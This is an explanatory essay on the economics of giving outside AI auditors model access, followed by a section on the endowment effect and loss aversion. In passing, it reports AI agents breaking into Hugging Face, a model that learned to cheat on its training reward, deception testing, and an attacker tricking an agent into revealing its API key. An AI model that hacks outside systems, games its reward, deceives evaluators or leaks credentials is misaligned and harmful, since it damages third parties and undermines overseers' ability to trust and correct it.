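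The token allowance matters as much as the number of runs. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that in one test by the British institute, AISI, raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and results were still improving at 100 million. An evaluator who stops early therefore underestimates the model. Each doubling of the allowance brings roughly the same gain, so steady improvement requires exponentially growing budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take a person an hour, and billions on one that would take a week.

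These figures allow a rough estimate of what the next generation of tests will cost. In the institute's network attacks, a million tokens cost about $0.85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and, by Help Net Security's figures, about $2.30 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those prices, a run of a billion tokens would cost $850 to $2,300, and a thousand such runs would cost $850,000 to $2.3 million. This fits Cottier's guess in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025) that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year. Cottier also found that the price of a given level of ability falls at least ninefold a year. An evaluator could save money by waiting, but by then many people could afford the ability that the evaluation was meant to warn about.

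Tests of whether AI can do AI research use chips as well as tokens, because the agents run experiments. METR gave agents continuous use of four servers of H100 chips and asked them to speed up the training of a small language model. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks its setup was wasteful.

Evaluators can reduce *h* by planning better. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that repeats a test only while the result remains uncertain. In nine trials on a typical evaluation, the method cut 57 to 97 per cent of the planned runs without changing the overall conclusions.

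The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. For an unreleased model, METR has to set up access controls and work out how a new interface behaves, and an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Some of that work falls on the developer. OpenAI says it gives evaluators instructions for getting the best performance from its models, and shares the models' reasoning when a test for deception requires it. Deeper audits take more staff time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview employees and inspect governance records and how the company allocates compute.

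### Small sums beside a developer's budget

These costs are arguably negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. According to leaked accounts summarised by Jason vs the Noise (2026), OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, or a little over $1,000 a second. That total included $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft for research and development.

| Item | Cost | Time OpenAI took to spend as much in 2025 |
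|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, one agent, one pass | $9,500 | 9 seconds |
| Nine models on nine sets of agent tasks, one pass | $40,000 | 37 seconds |
| The same, eight passes | $320,000 | 5 minutes |
| METR's tokens for the Hugging Face investigation | $400,000 | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 runs of a billion tokens each | $850,000 to $2.3 million | 13 to 36 minutes |

If OpenAI had made a hundred loans the size of METR's in 2025, their total list price would have been $40 million, about 0.4 per cent of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research.

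METR's team used about $22,000 of tokens per person per day in August. OpenAI put its own median researcher at just over $600 a day in the middle of that month, and the heaviest tenth at more than $7,000, about a third of METR's figure. By October, the heaviest tenth were using $23,000 a day, slightly more than METR's team had used in August.

Total spending does not appear in the lending condition, though. A company with $34 billion to spend still loses by making a loan that costs it $400,000 and brings $300,000 of benefit. Size matters because it makes a large *B* easy to reach. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025. If an audit won enough trust to raise that by 0.01 per cent, it would bring in $1.3 million, of which about $560,000 would remain at a 43 per cent margin, more than the cost of the loan in the example.

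### The cost of a delayed release

A test that delays a launch can cost a developer far more than the compute it uses. Policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in June 2026 that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay therefore cuts into a short earning period. Ball was writing about US government limits on who could use new models, but his argument applies equally when an auditor asks for another week.

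OpenAI's 2025 revenue averaged roughly $250 million a week. If a new model raised revenue by a tenth while it led the market, delaying its release by a week would forgo about $25 million, more than sixty times the cost of the loan in the example. The tenth is a guess, and the loss is permanent only if the model's lead ends on a date set by a rival's next release. If every developer had to wait for similar tests, the earning period would start later but last about as long.

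Delay is also avoidable. A developer can give the auditor an early checkpoint to test while its own staff finish their tests, though the launched version may differ, as it did with GPT-4. METR's minimum of one to two weeks fits within the three weeks it had with GPT-5. AISI's *Optimal stopping* observes that evaluations are growing longer while release cycles leave less time for them, so this margin is shrinking. Ball's argument is therefore a good reason to keep pre-launch tests short, but not to refuse reviews that don't hold up a launch, such as METR's Frontier Risk Report or the work of an embedded evaluator.

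### Whether cost can explain refusal

Developers lent more in 2026 even as chips grew scarce and *v* rose, which suggests that compute was not the main obstacle. Four of them gave METR access to their best internal models during the run on chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators in the autumn, when chip rents were still high. But *B* was probably rising too, which weakens this evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, a credible outside investigation was worth more to OpenAI than it would have been a year earlier.

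A better test is whether the developer will accept payment, since one that objected only to the cost would let the auditor cover it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, a government body that could have paid. Ten runs would have come to $125,000 even at the inflated $12,500 a run for the earlier Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was already serving the new model to its approved partners. The price of compute is therefore very unlikely to have been the reason.

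Cost better explains why small applicants get little. Each borrower needs vetting, a contract and someone to answer questions, and a smaller loan needs almost as much of this work. Suppose a university researcher wants $5,000 of tokens for a model that is not on sale, and the arrangements take 40 staff hours at $500 each. The loan costs the developer $25,000, four-fifths of it for staff time. Granting a hundred such requests would take 4,000 staff hours, about two employees' working time for a year, to give away $500,000 of tokens.

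## Trade secrets, security and unwelcome findings

A developer that gives outside auditors access to a model takes on two risks besides the direct expense. The auditors may leak the developer's secrets, or they may find something it would rather keep from the public, a court or a regulator. Developers talk openly about leaks but much less about unwelcome findings, although limits on what auditors may publish protect them against both.

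### How access can leak secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a developer may want to keep private, including the weights, the architecture (the number, size and type of the model's layers), the training methods and data, and the details of the safeguards. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its developer, and someone who knows how a filter works can evade it more easily.

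Architecture and training methods are valuable because they save compute. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned a developer's methods three months before it would have found them itself could match the developer with about 23 per cent less compute than it would otherwise need (1 − 2^(−3/8)). OpenAI paid Microsoft about $2.6 billion a quarter for research and development in 2025, so a rival spending as much would save roughly $600 million in those three months. That figure assumes a complete leak of methods, and the developer's loss may differ from the rival's gain.

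Ordinary audit access can reveal part of this. Word probabilities can save an auditor tens of thousands of queries, but they also reveal information about the architecture. In its last step, a model multiplies an internal list of, say, 4,000 numbers by a fixed table to get a score for each of perhaps 100,000 possible tokens. The lists of scores vary in only 4,000 independent directions, however many replies an auditor collects, so anyone with 5,000 complete lists can work out the width of the model's last internal layer.

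Auditor access also makes models easier to copy. Customers can already try to distil a model by training another on its answers, but evaluators' files would be more useful for this because they contain material that customers cannot buy, such as answers from unreleased models and raw chains of thought.

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI also feared that outside evaluators' staff, once inside the company, could take proprietary information to rivals. The companies and evaluators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now works with both companies, so the bar cannot have become a rule for whole organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced its November agreements, includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cool-off periods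 and a secure on-site environment.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, a standard that an association of evaluators wrote for independent testing. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose if a competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it.

### How well evaluators keep secrets

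METR sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers who evaluate an unreleased model can prompt it or read its answers. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to people who know which model it is, and they work on a secret copy of METR's code. Staff must not bet on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. In its policy, METR also warns them that even saying it lacks access to a model reveals information.

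These rules mainly guard against careless talk and break-ins. They limit how much any one person knows, but they can't stop former employees from remembering what they learned.

On 31 August, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, a researcher who had no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app, which AI had largely written, had a flaw that silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key, which gives access to a developer's models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credits, more than METR's team used in the whole Hugging Face investigation.

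The key gave access only to public models, so the attacker got nothing a paying customer could not have bought. But the free credits helped the theft go unnoticed. METR was not paying, so no budget ran out, and it had no way to put a spending limit on the key. Its staff were also accustomed to very heavy usage and strange error messages.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get at frontier models. The hackers probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. At the time, METR had mistakenly left open a way to query a database of test results, which accidentally included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the hole. METR's records show no sign that the attackers discovered it, although they had probed the same entry point.

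METR believes that nobody took sensitive data in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and added spending alerts where it could. The episode supports both sides of the argument, because an evaluator that takes security seriously apparently kept its secrets safe, but the May exposure was an accident that an outsider happened to notice. An evaluator trusted by several developers is also an attractive target, since a single break-in could expose all of them.

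### What developers can see of evaluators' tests

Evaluators also have secrets. Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as an overlap between what a model's owner wants to keep private and what the evaluator needs to know. The problem is mutual if the evaluator also wants to keep private something the owner needs to know.

When an auditor tests a closed model through the developer's interface, every question passes through the developer's servers. If the developer records the questions and they end up in training data, later models may score well because they have seen the test. A developer that knows how an evaluator scores answers could also be tempted to train for the score. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 only on their "semi-private" questions and held back the fully private set. Some tests about hacking or weapons also contain information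 that would be dangerous if leaked.

A developer could also give the evaluator one version of a model and customers another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest labeling each version with an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators check whether the two versions match without learning anything else about the model.

Evaluators who distrust a developer may hold back their best tests, which makes the audit less useful to the developer. Cryptographic and hardware methods might protect both sides, but most work on secure access has addressed only the developer's privacy.

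### Fear of what an audit will find

According to *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers*, a short forum post, developers limit access because they don't want headlines about researchers getting their models to do frightening things. The post also mentions a suggestion that developers want to make joining them the only way for safety researchers to get good access, but its writer doubts this matters much.

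Legal liability is a more concrete worry. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An outside report with an hour-by-hour account of what a company's agents did would help anyone bringing such a case. Bucknall and colleagues mention a similar motive for keeping training data secret, since secrecy can make copyright claims harder to prove.

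Findings also reach lawmakers. METR says its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on 30 September about the Hugging Face attack and similar problems across the industry. In its report on the OpenAI programme, NPR said that recent outside work on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development had alarmed some people in the field, and that some were calling for new regulation. Bad news may be especially costly for Anthropic and OpenAI now, because they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations and may soon sell shares to the public.

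One reply to the fear of unwelcome findings is that an audit only uncovers faults that already exist. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the lawsuit followed, and neither required an audit. If a fault is going to surface, the developer is better off learning of it early and privately. This argument is weaker for faults that might never surface, or might surface only after the shares are sold. It also gives a developer a reason to want the audit but not the published report.

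### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on, according to one person familiar with them.

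Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, but that it removed confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

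Redaction causes disputes because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, how a developer rewards a model during training is valuable to rivals and may also explain why the model learned to cheat. A person who knew of earlier dealings told Reuters that this overlap led to arguments and redactions. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it doesn't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evaluators more and have them publish evidence and conclusions.

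The terms that followed were milder than the reported demands. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential material, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. Transluce, by contrast, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

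These terms give some indication of which fear lay behind the demands. A company worried only about trade secrets just needs to remove the technical details. Approving a whole report would also protect it from embarrassing conclusions, so the demands Reuters described in early October went further than secrecy required. Anthropic's approval right over new evaluators also goes further, although a newcomer may misunderstand the systems it describes. The rule on employees' remarks falls somewhere in between, since OpenAI could use it to hold back an unflattering comment that contains no secret, but Apollo could report that OpenAI had done so.

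Developers can also influence a report without any contractual right to do so. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions. They admitted that fear of losing future invitations had affected both the redactions and the writing. They also praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

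Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access to influence current evaluations. He imagines an evaluator who gets a job offer from the company during the evaluation and fears losing both the job and the next invitation if the report is less than glowing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants.

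The Hugging Face report, though cautious, was not flattering, since it described the scale of the attack and the agents' bad behaviour in detail. But readers can't tell how much harsher it would have been if METR had not needed another invitation.

### The evaluators' open letter

On 18 September, while the talks were under way, an association of evaluators published its own terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had more than 100 signatories at first, and more than 200 researchers had signed by October. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. The letter sets five conditions:

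1. Evaluators must be independent and have full editorial control. No frontier developer may own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company should bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and should have a direct line to the company's board. Companies may redact for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
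4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that does not disappear when they report bad news.
5. Their access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The third condition allows for developers' legitimate secrets. Its time limit is sensible because a technique loses commercial value as rivals find their own improvements. If algorithms improve at the pace estimated above, a year-old training secret is worth much less than a new one.

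Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed the letter in a personal capacity. All three organisations later accepted terms that fell short of what the letter asked for. SecureBio, for example, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator that refuses a limited offer may get no access, so accepting one is weak evidence that it considers the terms good enough.

### The OpenAI dismissals

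A developer's own staff can leak secrets to an auditor, which was the accusation in a public dispute at OpenAI. In early October, the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who later accused it of retreating from Altman's promise. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they were dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

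The researchers' accounts are in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that in the exit call OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing intellectual property. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

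Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes OpenAI's full reply. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

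Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received a full explanation. thezvi thought the company's first statement was consistent with anything from a pretext to conduct no employer could overlook.

Whoever is right, employees who think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator will say less, and the evaluator will learn less from the same staff time. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". They also asked it to keep its promise on embedded auditors. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

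### Precedent

Granting one request for access can make the next harder to refuse. Altman promised employee-like access days after Amodei did, and the open letter then asked every frontier company to admit several organisations.

Developers can limit this by calling an arrangement a pilot and giving each auditor different terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for varying the terms, because doing so lets the company decide how much each auditor learns.

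Lending compute to an auditor sets a costly precedent only when it leads to loans that the developer would otherwise have refused. Suppose a developer lends $400,000 of compute for an audit worth $500,000 to it. On its own, this loan leaves the developer $100,000 better off. But if two more requests of the same size follow, for audits worth only $300,000 each, and the developer feels unable to decline them, it loses $100,000 on each. Counting those losses, the first loan costs $600,000, and the developer should have refused it. If the later audits are worth more than they cost, the precedent does no harm.

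### Whether anyone is able to audit

Developers have a further reason to hold back if no outside auditor can do the job. In 2024, an Anthropic employee argued publicly that no third party could yet carry out a proper safety audit, and pointed out that METR itself had disclaimed the role. Someone from METR replied that METR had limited capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice. But they thought developers' unwillingness to share access and information was the bigger obstacle, especially for lighter work such as reviewing a company's safety plan or placing one observer inside it.

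METR has since grown, raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Between March and early November it published eight evaluations, reviews and stress tests of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models and safety work, in addition to its joint risk report and the Hugging Face investigation.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that AI companies and evaluators agree that current tests cannot ensure AI systems always behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that evaluators can infer little from the results about how a model behaves outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations get less accurate as systems become more complex. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, admitted afterwards that researchers lack good methods for understanding many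 AI agents working together.

No auditor can certify that an advanced model is safe, but auditors can still check whether a company's account of an incident matches its logs, or whether its monitoring catches a simulated attack. Refusing access also keeps them from getting the practice they need. For METR, at least, developers' willingness to give access now seems to be a bigger limit than its own experience, since METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment at OpenAI but got a first assessment of one training run. Newer evaluators may well be held back more by inexperience.

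### Adding both risks to the lending condition

With the two risks included, a developer gains by lending when

*B > h·v + s·w + p·L + q·D*

Here *p* is the chance that the loan leads to a leak, and *L* is the developer's loss if it does. *q* is the chance of a damaging finding, and *D* is the developer's loss from that finding. Both chances should include only the risk that the loan adds, since a secret that thousands of employees already know might leak anyway, and a fault might come to light without an auditor.

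The earlier example had 50,000 chip-hours at $6 each and 200 staff hours at $500 each. Suppose, using invented figures, that a leak has a 0.1 per cent chance and would cost $500 million, and that a damaging finding has a 10 per cent chance and would cost $20 million.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, *h·v* | 50,000 × $6 | $300,000 |
| Staff time, *s·w* | 200 × $500 | $100,000 |
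| Leak, *p·L* | 0.1% × $500 million | $500,000 |
| Damaging finding, *q·D* | 10% × $20 million | $2,000,000 |
| Total | | $2,900,000 |

The total rises from $0.4 million to $2.9 million, and compute is about a tenth of it. An auditor who paid for the compute would reduce the cost only to $2.6 million. When compute and staff were the only costs, doubling the price of a chip-hour was enough to reverse the decision, but now it adds about 10 per cent to the total.

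The condition also shows why a developer might want to control publication even if this hurt its reputation. Suppose the audit is worth $3 million to the developer, mostly because customers and investors would trust the result. If the auditor can publish freely, the developer gains $100,000. If a right to approve the report cut the chance of a damaging finding being published to 1 per cent, the total cost would fall to $1.1 million. Even if that right halved the value of the audit, to $1.5 million, the developer would gain $400,000. The public would be worse off, because much of the developer's loss in *q·D* comes from publishing information that protects other people.

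These figures depend on the two guessed probabilities. If both were ten times smaller, the total would be $650,000 and compute would be 46 per cent of it. If the chance of a leak were 1 per cent, the total would be $7.4 million and compute would be 4 per cent of it. Experience can't yet narrow the range much. Thirty audits without a leak would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance is below about 10 per cent per audit, which is a hundred times the figure in the example.

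## The endowment effect and loss aversion

The lending condition gives each resource the same value for someone who holds it as for someone who wants it. Experiments with everyday goods suggest that people often ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. The economist Richard Thaler named this pattern the endowment effect in 1980. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe an economist they knew who had bought wine at $10 a bottle. When the bottles would have sold for $200 each at auction, he occasionally drank one but would neither sell nor buy at that price.

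Economists describe the gap as the difference between willingness to accept, the lowest price at which an owner would sell, and willingness to pay, the highest price a buyer would give. Standard theory predicts that the two should be almost equal for a cheap object such as a mug, because owning it should not change how much a person likes it and makes them only negligibly richer.

### Mugs and chocolate bars

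*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) reports a simple test. Knetsch gave 76 students at the University of Victoria a coffee mug, let them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered to swap the mug for a 400-gram bar of Swiss chocolate. To swap, a student only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper. Another 87 students got the chocolate first and could swap it for a mug. A third group of 55 started with nothing and chose between the two.

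| Group | Ended with the mug | Ended with the chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Started with the mug | 89% | 11% |
| Started with the chocolate | 10% | 90% |
| Started with neither | 56% | 44% |

If ownership made no difference, about 44 per cent of the mug holders and 56 per cent of the chocolate holders would have swapped. Only 11 and 10 per cent did, respectively.

The result does not show how strong the effect was. In their review of the field, *The Endowment Effect*, Ericson and Fuster (2013) point out that if most students liked the two goods about equally, a very slight preference for the one they already had could produce the whole pattern.

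Knetsch's second test measured the effect in dollars. He gave 41 students two small chocolate bars each and asked for the smallest sum they would take for both. He gave another 39 students two dollars each and asked how many bars they would need in exchange. A random draw then set the terms of trade, so nobody could gain by misstating a price. On average, students who began with the chocolate valued a bar at about $1.83, and those who began with the money valued it at about $0.90.

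### A market for mugs

Some economists suspected that the gap came from bargaining habits or confusion and would disappear in a proper market. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler tested this in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). In their first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University traded vouchers that the experimenters would redeem for cash. Each voucher had a stated value that differed from student to student. Half the students owned a voucher and half could buy one. Each student went through a list of prices and marked whether they would trade at each one, and the experimenters found the price at which supply met demand.

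The students then traded mugs under the same rules. The experimenters put a mug that sold for $6 in the university bookstore in front of every second student, 22 in all. Since they handed out the mugs without regard to taste, about half of the 22 students who liked mugs most would have started without one, so about 11 mugs should have changed hands. The students traded in four mug markets, and the experimenters picked one at random to count. Four markets for boxed pens followed.

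| Market | Trades expected in each round | Trades made | Owners' median price | Buyers' median price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouchers | 11 | 12, 11, 10 | Same as buyers' | Same as owners' |
| Mugs | 11 | 4, 1, 2, 2 | $5.25 | $2.25 to $2.75 |
| Pens | 11 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | $1.75 to $2.50 | $0.75 |

The vouchers served as a control. Students traded them almost exactly as theory predicted, so the rules were not too confusing or troublesome to follow. Across four such experiments, students made 91 per cent of the expected trades in vouchers but 31 per cent of the expected trades in goods. A fifth experiment drew the price at random so that students could not hope to influence it. They agreed to six trades where 14.5 were expected, and the median price was $5.75 for owners and $2.25 for buyers.

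The 1990 paper concludes that the gap did not shrink with practice. That is true of the Cornell mugs, but in the fourth experiment the ratio of owners' to buyers' median prices fell from 3.8 in the first mug market to 1.8 in the fifth, and trades rose from six to eight.

The same researchers also tested the Coase theorem, the claim that when bargaining costs nothing, a good ends up with whoever values it most, no matter who had it first. They paired students and let each pair haggle as long as it liked. Of 35 pairs, 29 traded a ticket worth $3 to its holder and $5 to the partner. When one partner instead owned a chocolate bar, only seven pairs traded it, against an expected 17.5.

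### Owners, choosers and buyers

Trades could be rare because owners dislike selling or because buyers dislike spending. To tell these explanations apart, Kahneman and colleagues added a third role in an experiment with 77 students. Sellers owned a mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices. Buyers said whether they would buy a mug at each price. Choosers had no mug and said, for each price, whether they would rather receive a mug or that amount of money.

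Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since both would go home with either a mug or the cash. But the median seller wanted $7.12, while the median chooser was content with $3.12. Buyers offered $2.87, close to the choosers' price. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore came from sellers' reluctance to part with the mug.

A later study by George Loewenstein and Daniel Kahneman, described in the 1991 review, tested whether owners come to like their possessions more. Half of a class of 63 received pens. Given a choice between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56 per cent of the pen owners took the pen, against 24 per cent of the other students. But the owners had not rated pens as more attractive than the others had. Owning the pen seems to have made it harder to give up without making it more appealing.

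### The loss-aversion formula

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler explain these results by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. In its simplest form, a person judges outcomes as changes from a reference point:

- a gain of *x* is worth *x*;
- a loss of *x* costs *λx*, where *λ* (lambda) is greater than 1.

The 1991 review put *λ* at about 2 for small and moderate sums of money. The gap between selling and buying prices follows from this. Suppose a mug is worth *m* dollars to someone who has no reason to feel a loss.

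An owner who sells the mug at price *p* gains *p* but feels a loss of *λm*, so the owner's willingness to accept is *λm*. A chooser compares two gains and takes the money if *p* ≥ *m*. A buyer gains the mug and gives up *p*. If the payment feels like a loss, it is weighted as *λp*, and the buyer pays at most *m/λ*. Otherwise, the buyer pays up to *m*. With *λ* = 2, the owner's minimum price is therefore four times the buyer's maximum if the payment feels like a loss, and twice the maximum if it does not.

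The experimenters repeated the chooser design with 117 students and left the price tags on the mugs. In the table below, *m* is $3.50, the median among choosers in that group.

| Role | Predicted price with *λ* = 2 | Median, 117 students | Median, 77 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | $7.00 | $7.00 | $7.12 |
| Chooser | $3.50 | $3.50 | $3.12 |
| Buyer | $1.75 if paying feels like a loss, $3.50 if not | $2.00 | $2.87 |

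The formula fits the sellers well in both groups, but the buyers' behavior differed between groups. Buyers in the larger group behaved almost as if spending money were a loss, while those in the smaller group behaved almost as if it were not. According to the 1991 review, people do not treat money spent on normal purchases as a loss unless the price seems unusually high.

Loss aversion also predicts fewer trades, because a trade needs a buyer who values the mug at least twice as much as its owner does. If values are spread evenly from zero upwards, a market with *λ* = 2 should produce two-thirds of the trades that would take place without loss aversion, or 40 per cent if spending also feels like a loss. The Cornell students made only 20 per cent of those trades with mugs. Part of the shortfall may arise because the students' values for the mugs did not start at zero, as no owner would sell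 for less than $2.25.

The formula works only if people count the mug and the money separately. Someone who adds everything into one total loses nothing by swapping a $5 mug for $5. For this reason, Kahneman and colleagues expected no endowment effect for the vouchers or for goods that people hold for resale.

### What people compare with

People judge losses against a reference point, which the early papers mostly took to be what a person already has. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) proposed that it is instead what the person recently expected to have. A worker who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if $50,000 is more than they have ever earned. Likewise, a merchant does not feel a loss when stock is sold, because they planned to sell it, but does feel a failed sale as a loss of money.

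In their model, people care about what they consume and also about gains and losses, which have a weight *η* (eta). Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $1 to a shopper. If the shopper did not expect to buy them, getting the shoes brings 1 + *η* and paying *p* costs *p*(1 + *ηλ*), so the highest acceptable price is (1 + *η*)/(1 + *ηλ*). A shopper who did expect to buy them would feel leaving without them as a loss, and will pay up to (1 + *ηλ*)/(1 + *η*). With *η* = 1 and *λ* = 3, which together make a loss count twice as much as a gain, the shopper will pay up to $0.50 for the shoes without expecting to buy them and up to $2 when expecting to.

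The model explains why people in a laboratory cling to a mug they do not expect to part with, while people who expect to trade do not. Ericson and Fuster tested it in 2011 by giving participants a mug and telling them their chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. When the chance was 10 per cent, 23 per cent said they would swap if they could, compared with 57 per cent when the chance was 90 per cent.

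Other tests went against the model. In *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, Heffetz and List (2011) varied only the probability that participants would end up owning a mug or a pen, and found no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce any of Knetsch's effect. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) describes markets in which participants might be forced to exchange their goods. The model predicts that a higher chance of forced exchange makes them more willing to trade, but the results contradicted this. Expectations may matter, but they are probably not the sole reference point.

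### Status quo bias and opportunity cost

Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named it in 1988, and the 1991 review summarises their experiments. In one, people imagined inheriting money and chose among four investments. Some read that much of the money was already in one of the four. An option became significantly more popular when it was the status quo, and its advantage grew with the number of alternatives.

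The endowment effect concerns the price people put on something they own, whereas status quo bias is a preference for any existing arrangement, including a default that nobody chose. When researchers offered people a default car insurance policy that was cheap but limited their right to sue, only 23 per cent paid extra for the full right. When the more expensive policy was the default, 53 per cent kept it. The wine owner's refusal to sell at $200 fits the endowment effect, but his refusal to buy another bottle at that price also fits status quo bias.

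Loss aversion can produce status quo bias, because people give more weight to the drawbacks of a change than to its advantages. Ericson and Fuster note that the bias can also come from switching costs or from people wanting to feel that their earlier choices were right.

Opportunity cost, by contrast, involves no bias. An owner who could sell a mug for $5 gives up $5 by keeping it, as does someone who chooses the mug over $5. A high selling price is therefore not evidence of an endowment effect if the owner has a good use for the thing. The evidence is the difference between the owner's price and the price the same person would name without owning it. In the experiment with 77 students, choosers valued a mug at about $3.12, and the other $4 of the sellers' price was the endowment effect.

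The endowment effect and loss aversion both affect how people perceive costs. Loss-averse people feel out-of-pocket payments more sharply than forgone gains, so they give opportunity costs too little weight. The 1991 review reports a telephone survey about a car dealer who raised the price of a scarce model by $200. The increase was called unfair by 71 per cent of respondents when it took the price above the list price, but by 42 per cent when it only removed a $200 discount.

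### How large the gap is

In 2002, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell pooled many experiments and found that selling prices for ordinary market goods were nearly three times buying prices. A 2014 meta-analysis by Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt also found a gap, which was smaller for ordinary goods than for environmental or health and safety goods.

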